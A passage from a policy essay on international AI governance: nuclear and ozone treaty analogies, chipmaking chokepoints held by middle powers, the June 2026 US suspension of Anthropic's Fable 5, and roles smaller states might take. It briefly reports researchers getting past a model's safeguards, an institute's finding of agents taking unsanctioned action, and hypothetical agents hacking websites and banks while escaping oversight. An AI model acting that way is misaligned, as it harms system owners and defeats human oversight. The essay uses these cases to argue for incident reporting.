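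### Whether nuclear comparisons mislead

Some prominent people in AI look to the nuclear record for a model. Guerreschi, who leads the campaign Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, says the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark have recommended the plan, though neither belongs to his group. He wants Trump and Xi to lead the treaty because he thinks one signed by a hundred other nations would be useless without them. Their leadership would change who negotiates but would not settle who goes first, the question on which Baruch and Gromyko disagreed.

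*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a commentary in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, is more sceptical. It argues that the hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, whereas nobody has agreed what counts as an AI incident. This is a good point, but Washington and Moscow had no written definition in 1963 either. They promised only in September 1971 to notify each other of accidental or unexplained incidents that might involve a nuclear detonation. A hotline can therefore be set up before the two sides agree on a definition. The delay would matter more with AI, because an official looking at strange traffic on a hospital network might need a definition to recognise an incident, whereas a leader doesn't need one to recognise a missile launch.

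Another of Pedrozo's objections to borrowing from the Cold War was that defining relations with China in those terms would itself be counterproductive for both countries.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on what inspectors would count. The IAEA assumes a country needs about eight kilograms of plutonium for a bomb, and that figure has stayed useful for decades because the physics doesn't change. The computing needed for a given AI capability falls by an estimated two thirds a year. At that rate, eight kilograms would shrink to about 100 grams in four years. Even the quick part of the non-proliferation talks, from the first confidential meetings to UN approval, took 21 months, which would be long enough for the computing requirement to fall about sevenfold.

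Dual use is a problem for both nuclear technology and AI, but a worse one for AI. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test, which it called a peaceful explosion, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian purposes. But ordinary reactor fuel is not bomb material, and inspectors can measure the difference. An AI model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can use the same skill to break into systems. Governments also ran the early nuclear programmes themselves, while private companies build the leading AI models and sell them to millions of customers. The ozone treaty is a better guide to regulating private companies because it worked through national laws on producers, though those producers could sell substitutes for the chemicals it restricted.

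Governments also disagree about what harm AI could do. After Hiroshima, nobody needed to explain what a nuclear war would do. Some experts fear AI could cause human extinction, while Trump has called the broader alarm a "hoax", as The Tribune notes. Governments may not need certainty to reach an agreement, though. They signed the Montreal Protocol weeks before scientists announced the measurements that tied the ozone hole over Antarctica to CFCs. But they already agreed that thinner ozone would mean more skin cancer, and they had little to lose by giving up spray cans.

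## What smaller countries can bring, and the roles open to them

China and India could bargain over the ozone treaty because other countries needed their help. In AI, smaller countries control several things that developers need, above all in chipmaking. But these countries would find it much easier to use that control against China than against the United States, because most of them depend on American technology, chips or military protection.

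### What each country controls

Four of the assets are used in making AI chips. Factories coat silicon wafers with photoresist, a light-sensitive material, and print circuits into it with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. The finished processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it to supply data fast enough. The shares below for memory and photoresist are rough industry estimates.

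| Asset | Share | Time to replace | Use against Washington's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch EUV machines | All of them | Perhaps until 2030 for China | Difficult, because they contain American parts |
| Taiwanese chipmaking | About 90% of the most advanced chips | More than four years per plant | Very unlikely, because Taiwan needs American arms |
| South Korean HBM | Roughly four fifths | A few years | Difficult, because Korean factories in China need American permits |
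| Japanese photoresist | Roughly 90% | Several years for the best grades | Possible, but Japan relies on American protection |
| Gulf money and energy | Up to $50 billion under discussion for OpenAI | Months for money, a few years for power | Unlikely, because Gulf data centres need American chips |
| The EU's market | About 17% of world output | No equivalent outside the US and China | Legal, but would invite retaliation |
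| British model testing | No meaningful market share | A year or two | Unlikely, because companies give access voluntarily |

The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, according to RUSI's *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML*. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of one to China. Chinese chipmakers turned to older deep ultraviolet machines and bought more than $13 billion worth of them between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). They can make advanced chips, including Huawei's, on these machines by exposing each wafer several times, but this costs more and produces more waste. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had a prototype EUV machine, and that people close to the project thought it might make working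 chips by 2030.

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers of chipmaking tools 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they refused, the Commerce Department could apply American law to foreign machines that contain American technology. ASML would then have to stop selling to China and stop servicing machines it has already sold there, which puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, complained to Trump directly. On 26 November 2026 his trade minister told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*). Dutch critics also point out that Washington let Nvidia keep selling advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

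This dispute is about whether ASML may sell to China. The Dutch government has never threatened to withhold machines from the factories that make American chips in order to win a say over AI rules, which would be a far bolder step. Refusing to deliver new machines would take a year or more to affect chip production, while refusing to service existing ones would affect it sooner. But ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego, so the American government could also halt production of new machines.

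Taiwan could do more damage, and sooner. If sales keep growing at the rate Epoch AI reports, the world will have about 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 135 million a year later. If Taiwan stopped making AI chips on 1 January 2027 and factories elsewhere supplied only their present 10% share, the total at the end of 2027 would be about 61 million. Replacing the lost production would take years. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there at the end of 2024. But Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States and hopes for American help against a Chinese invasion, so its government is very unlikely to threaten to stop production. TSMC has also complied with American restrictions before. In 2020 new rules required it to stop making chips for Huawei, one of its largest customers, and it did so within months.

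South Korea is exposed in a similar way. Micron, an American company, makes most of the HBM that SK Hynix and Samsung do not. Both Korean companies also own large memory factories in China and need American permission to bring new equipment into them.

When a country uses a chokepoint, its customers look for other suppliers, which weakens its next threat. In July 2019, during a quarrel over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and a third chip material. Korean factories kept running, and the Korean government began paying for domestic substitutes. Korean companies soon found other sources of hydrogen fluoride, but years later they still bought most of their photoresist from Japan. Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

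The Gulf states offer money and electricity. In May 2026, funds from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were discussing an investment of up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to TechRound (2026). Other investors could supply that amount, which is about 7% of what American companies were expected to spend on data centres and other capital projects in 2026. Electricity is harder to replace quickly. Abu Dhabi plans a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus, with more than four times the capacity of the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, but the campus can't operate without chips that need American export licences.

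The EU has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, require companies to withdraw them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The maximum fine would be $1.2 billion for the hypothetical company with $40 billion in revenue discussed earlier. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, found that no other jurisdiction in their sample imposes a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models.

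It is less clear whether European rules change what companies do elsewhere. When the EU passed its data-protection law, companies rebuilt their systems to comply and then used them everywhere, because running a second, weaker system would have cost more. One researcher cited by Schwab and colleagues argues that AI is different, since a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers fuller documentation. Another replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would be expensive. Both could be right about different rules, since companies can limit extra documentation to Europe but will probably apply required changes to the model everywhere.

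Britain's main asset is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. In July 2026 it disclosed nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Few governments have staff who could produce such a report. But companies voluntarily give AISI access to unreleased models, and the US government has its own testing centre, so Britain would lose influence quickly if it used that access to make threats.

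### The June 2026 suspension

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model: Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected partners who used it to defend their systems against hackers. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives this account, and an American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, including Americans, though its older models stayed available.

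The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work and that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The company has an interest in playing the problem down.

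American organisations got access back first. On 26 June the government let about 100 that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and fix them. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after foreign customers had been without it for about nineteen days. Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still arranging their access with the government. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes unnamed sources who said some Indian agencies and companies had recently received access to Mythos. These users in India, Anthropic's second-largest market, were probably among those waiting.

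The immediate harm was small because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could go back to an older model. The precedent matters more, since this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The order made no exception for allies, so British users lost access even though AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

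An ally that depends on an American model now knows that it can lose access within hours, for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. What happened doesn't show that Washington would withhold a model to punish an ally, because the government was reacting to a security report and Americans lost access too.

### Cloud services and military protection

Cloud services are harder to give up than a model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 70% of Europe's cloud computing, and moving a tax authority's records to another provider would take years. The Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him in 2025. Microsoft says it never stopped serving the court itself. The court later decided to replace its Microsoft office software.

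Military protection is even harder to replace, and the United States has used it as leverage. In March 2025 it stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing Ukraine over peace talks. Japan and South Korea host tens of thousands of American troops and rely on American nuclear weapons to deter attacks. A Japanese government that threatened to withhold photoresist over AI rules would have to consider how North Korea and China would react if the United States reduced its protection.

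American pressure also works faster than pressure from middle powers. Washington can cut off a model or an intelligence feed the day it decides to. A halt in Taiwanese chip shipments would take weeks or months to slow an American laboratory, an EU investigation could take a year, and a refusal to sell EUV machines would take longer still. In a dispute lasting a few weeks, only the United States could do serious damage. Middle powers therefore have more influence when they negotiate slowly, before a crisis, over things the United States will need for years.

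### What governments are doing

| Government | Call for Control, at its launch in September 2026 | San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Signed | Did not sign | Coalitions of like-minded countries |
| Britain | Did not sign | Signed | Testing, and common principles through the G20 |
| India | Did not sign | Signed | Ties with several groups |
| EU | Commission president signed | Expected to sign; outcome unclear | Binding law |
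| Singapore | Signed | Signed | Bringing both sides' researchers together |
| UAE | Signed | Signed | Investment and data centres |
| Qatar | Did not sign | Signed | Investment |

Canada has advocated a coalition most openly. In autumn 2026 its AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for like-minded countries to build and govern AI together, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). But Canada has few chips. BetaKit also reported that a policy adviser at the Ottawa meeting in June complained that Carney's Davos speech had led to little. Carney may see no contradiction between such a coalition and the US-led one he reportedly accepted in June, since Canada would have some influence in either.

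Britain is preparing for its G20 presidency in 2027. It is strengthening its cyber defences and considering a law that would require companies to report serious AI incidents. Chatham House sees the Call for Control as promising and wants Britain to coordinate the middle powers. Britain's absence from the original list could even help at the G20, where any text will need American consent. But its signature on the San Francisco Declaration could hurt it in Beijing, which may doubt that a member of an American technology group is an "honest broker".

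India belongs to Pax Silica but not to China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). India has argued that governance must not lock in the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it. The Tribune advises the government to use the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, both of which want Indian customers, and to press for its own definitions of "incident" and "capability threshold" before the two settle them alone. India would give up little by doing this, but it would have to say what it wants, which it has so far avoided.

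Singapore has found a role as a convener, which doesn't depend on size. In April 2025 it brought together researchers from American and Chinese institutions, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Tsinghua University, and published the AI safety research priorities they had agreed on. People from both countries could sign the document partly because it listed research topics rather than rules.

Most middle powers have done less to govern AI at home than abroad. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that sixteen have provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions are binding, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models can act on their findings. A government could, without waiting for a treaty, make its provisions binding and give its evaluators the power to act. If Canada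 or Japan required developers to report serious incidents under its own law, it would have something to offer a coalition or a superpower.

### Signing both declarations

Australia, Singapore and the UAE signed both the Call for Control and the US-led San Francisco Declaration. One reading is that the two texts cover different subjects, oversight of models and security of supply chains, and a government can want both.

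Another reading is that these countries are hedging. They do not know which group will write the rules, so they want a place in each. Australia's agreement to hold an AI dialogue with China, days after it signed the American text, fits this reading. So does Kazakhstan's decision to sign the Call for Control and join both Pax Silica and WAICO. According to RUSI, Kazakhstan joined the latter two because it needs technology from both superpowers and wants a say in the rules.

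The signatures may instead reveal little, because signing a non-binding text requires no sacrifice. A conflict between the two texts would be more informative. Suppose an international evaluator asks the UAE for records from an American-owned data centre in Abu Dhabi. The Call for Control favours giving qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks, but Washington might claim that the records are sensitive technology under the San Francisco Declaration. The UAE would probably side with Washington, because it needs more chips from the US.

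The UAE has already faced one such choice. Its AI company G42 had to give up Chinese hardware to get priority access to Nvidia's chips through a partnership with Microsoft. Ahmad Shadid, the founder of a company that works on secure AI computing, told TechRound that the Gulf's neutrality depends on American chips and that the region is "downstream" of one side. Raphaël Peyret, who advises Gulf companies on AI, disagreed. He thinks Gulf countries deliberately work with everyone to protect their sovereignty, and that their start-ups use whatever is cheapest and works best, including Chinese open-weight models. He also thought developers were extremely likely to keep offering their models abroad, so rules made elsewhere would matter less than people feared, but about a month later Washington barred foreigners from using Fable 5.

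Shadid's argument is stronger for chips and frontier models, while Peyret's is stronger for anything a country can download. The Gulf states can use DeepSeek's models while investing in OpenAI, but they cannot buy large numbers of Nvidia chips on terms Washington rejects.

How long a country can stay neutral also depends on what the superpowers want from AI. AI Frontiers describes three possible worlds. If both superpowers treat AI as a weapon, they will share it only with a trusted circle, and other countries will have to choose a patron, make themselves indispensable and prove they can stop leaks. If both treat AI as something to sell, a country can deal with both and mainly needs enough income to pay for it. The hardest case is if Washington restricts its best models while Beijing gives its own away. Siding with the United States would then be expensive, but a country that took the cheaper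 Chinese models might later need the restricted ones.

American policy in 2026 had elements of the first two worlds. The administration promoted American AI abroad but briefly stopped foreigners from using the best of it. China has promoted open-weight models throughout. The third of these worlds is therefore the closest match so far, and it gives countries reason to keep Chinese models as a fallback even when they side with the United States.

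### Six roles in a superpower deal

If the United States and China agree on limits or a reporting system and then look for help, smaller states could take several roles, and some could combine two or three.

| Role | What the superpowers gain | What the smaller state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Early member | Fewer places to evade the rules | The bargaining power of a holdout |
| Supplier with a seat | Records for counting chips, and control over new ones | Sales, and some commercial secrecy |
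| Neutral inspector | Findings that other governments believe | Close alignment with either side |
| Host or mediator | Somewhere to meet, and a go-between in a crisis | Freedom to criticise either side |
| Drafter of standards | A tested text that neither rival wrote | Its own stricter preferences |
| Member of a bargaining bloc | One negotiation instead of dozens | Separate deals of its own |

**Early members.** The most valuable early members would be countries with many data centres, such as Malaysia and the UAE. In return for joining, they could ask for concessions such as an end to American licence requirements for chips they register with the deal's inspectors. Governments that wait may get better terms, as China and India did on ozone, so an early member should insist on a clause that gives it any advantage later members win. The superpowers have a reason to grant this, because without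 it every government would do better to wait.

Companies in a few smaller countries hold records that would help inspectors count AI chips. Each Nvidia B200 chip uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so one million B200s listed in a registry should account for about eight million stacks. If the memory companies had sold 8.4 million stacks for these chips, the extra 400,000 would be enough for another 50,000 chips. Some of the extra stacks would be faulty or still in storage, but inspectors would know whom to question. The check would get weaker if Chinese companies learned to make large amounts of HBM and did not open their records.

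In return, South Korea or the Netherlands could ask for a seat on the governing council. Under MIRI's draft treaty the council decides by consensus, so a seat would bring a veto, which the superpowers may refuse to give a country for making one component. A vote limited to rules about that component would be easier to grant. Beijing will also have less reason to give the Dutch a seat once China has its own EUV machines.

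Proposals to control chips would make existing suppliers more important. Scher and colleagues recommend keeping advanced chip supply chains in a small group of countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that states controlling chip exports use that power to support international inspections and prevent any country from becoming an unregulated "compute haven". Both ideas would suit the Netherlands and Taiwan. India, which is trying to build a chip industry, would have to accept permanent dependence on foreign suppliers or ask for an exception.

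**Neutral inspectors.** The countries best qualified to inspect are rarely the most neutral. Britain has skilled testers but shares intelligence with the United States. Singapore has good relations with both superpowers but has signed an American declaration on protecting technology. Switzerland looks more neutral, though it would have to hire many engineers.

Each superpower could instead choose some of the inspectors. Under the Korean armistice of 1953, the American-led side chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The American side accused the Polish and Czechoslovak members of obstructing inspections in the North, and stopped inspections in the South in 1956. A single team that both sides accept would be harder to assemble but more likely to finish its reports. The country providing it would have to prevent its own companies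 and intelligence services from seeing what the team learned, and would anger at least one superpower whenever the team found a violation.

**Hosts and mediators.** Washington and Beijing do not need a mediator at present. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and Bessent and Vice-Premier He talked for about eight hours in New York in September. The two countries would need a mediator more if relations broke down, which is also when an AI accident would be most dangerous. In mid-November, according to VOA, people briefed on the talks told Reuters that the incident channel was not yet working and that the two sides still relied on contact between senior officials. A trusted third country could run a permanently staffed office to pass on warnings, though this would add a delay and the host would see information both sides wanted to hide.

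Hosting joint tests would be more useful for now. According to VOA, Bessent said before Shenzhen that the two governments would discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI. American and Chinese engineers could run such tests together in Singapore on older models, without entering each other's laboratories. Hosting data centres under Plan A would be much riskier, because American or Chinese forces might try to seize them if the deal collapsed.

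**Drafting standards** is probably the most accessible role, because it requires expertise rather than power. Schwab and colleagues find the same gaps in middle powers' incident rules that another study found in California's law and the EU's AI Act. The rules don't require anyone to report near misses, and they have no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report or to escalate a case because the harm would be irreversible. Britain could fill these gaps in its planned law and offer the wording to Washington and Beijing.

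An American AI agent might break into twenty government websites in different countries and take almost nothing from each. Every incident could fall below the reporting threshold, although together they would show that the agent had escaped. A rule on related incidents would require the developer to report the pattern. The country drafting the text would still have to compromise. A text that both superpowers could adopt would probably leave out mandatory tests before release, and a government that had campaigned for such tests would have to defend a weaker document at home.

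**Bargaining blocs.** Countries that have little to offer individually may get more by negotiating together. The African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations could offer to bring all its members into a deal in return for money, computing power or guaranteed access to models. The superpowers would save time and get wider support. But each member would have to refuse better offers made to it individually, which would be hard to enforce. A bloc whose members all want the same thing, such as cheap access to models, would hold together better than one that includes chip suppliers, who have more to gain from negotiating separately.

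### Countries with none of these assets

Most poorer countries make no part of an AI chip, have little money to invest and are small markets for AI companies. AI Frontiers expects them to have very little leverage. Even training people for skilled digital work may not help, because AI is likely to disrupt those jobs most.

African countries are often absent when others write the rules. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 AI convention, and none was African. Five were Latin American and the rest were high-income OECD members. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council's AI committee only in 2025, after the text was finished. African governments do have ideas about how to regulate AI. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI developers in the sample that Schwab and colleagues examined. But a law has little effect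 on a company that has no office in the country and could leave without losing much revenue.

Poorer countries have votes at the UN, and China and the United States compete for their support. As long as that competition lasts, a government could use China's offers of training and a vote in WAICO to ask Washington for more. The two superpowers might lose interest in that support if they reached a deal with each other, so countries that want something from such a deal have a reason to ask for it now.

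They can also promise not to host forbidden projects. A poor country with cheap electricity could attract a developer who wanted to escape the rules, though the developer would have to bring the chips. The promise would matter more later, when dangerous training runs needed fewer chips.

Poorer countries may find it easier to win rights that require almost nothing from the superpowers. For example, they could ask for the same warning that Washington and Beijing promise each other. If an American AI agent broke into a bank in Kampala, the US government would have to tell Uganda what it would tell China after a similar break-in. Uganda would still have to pay for staff who could act on the warning at any hour.
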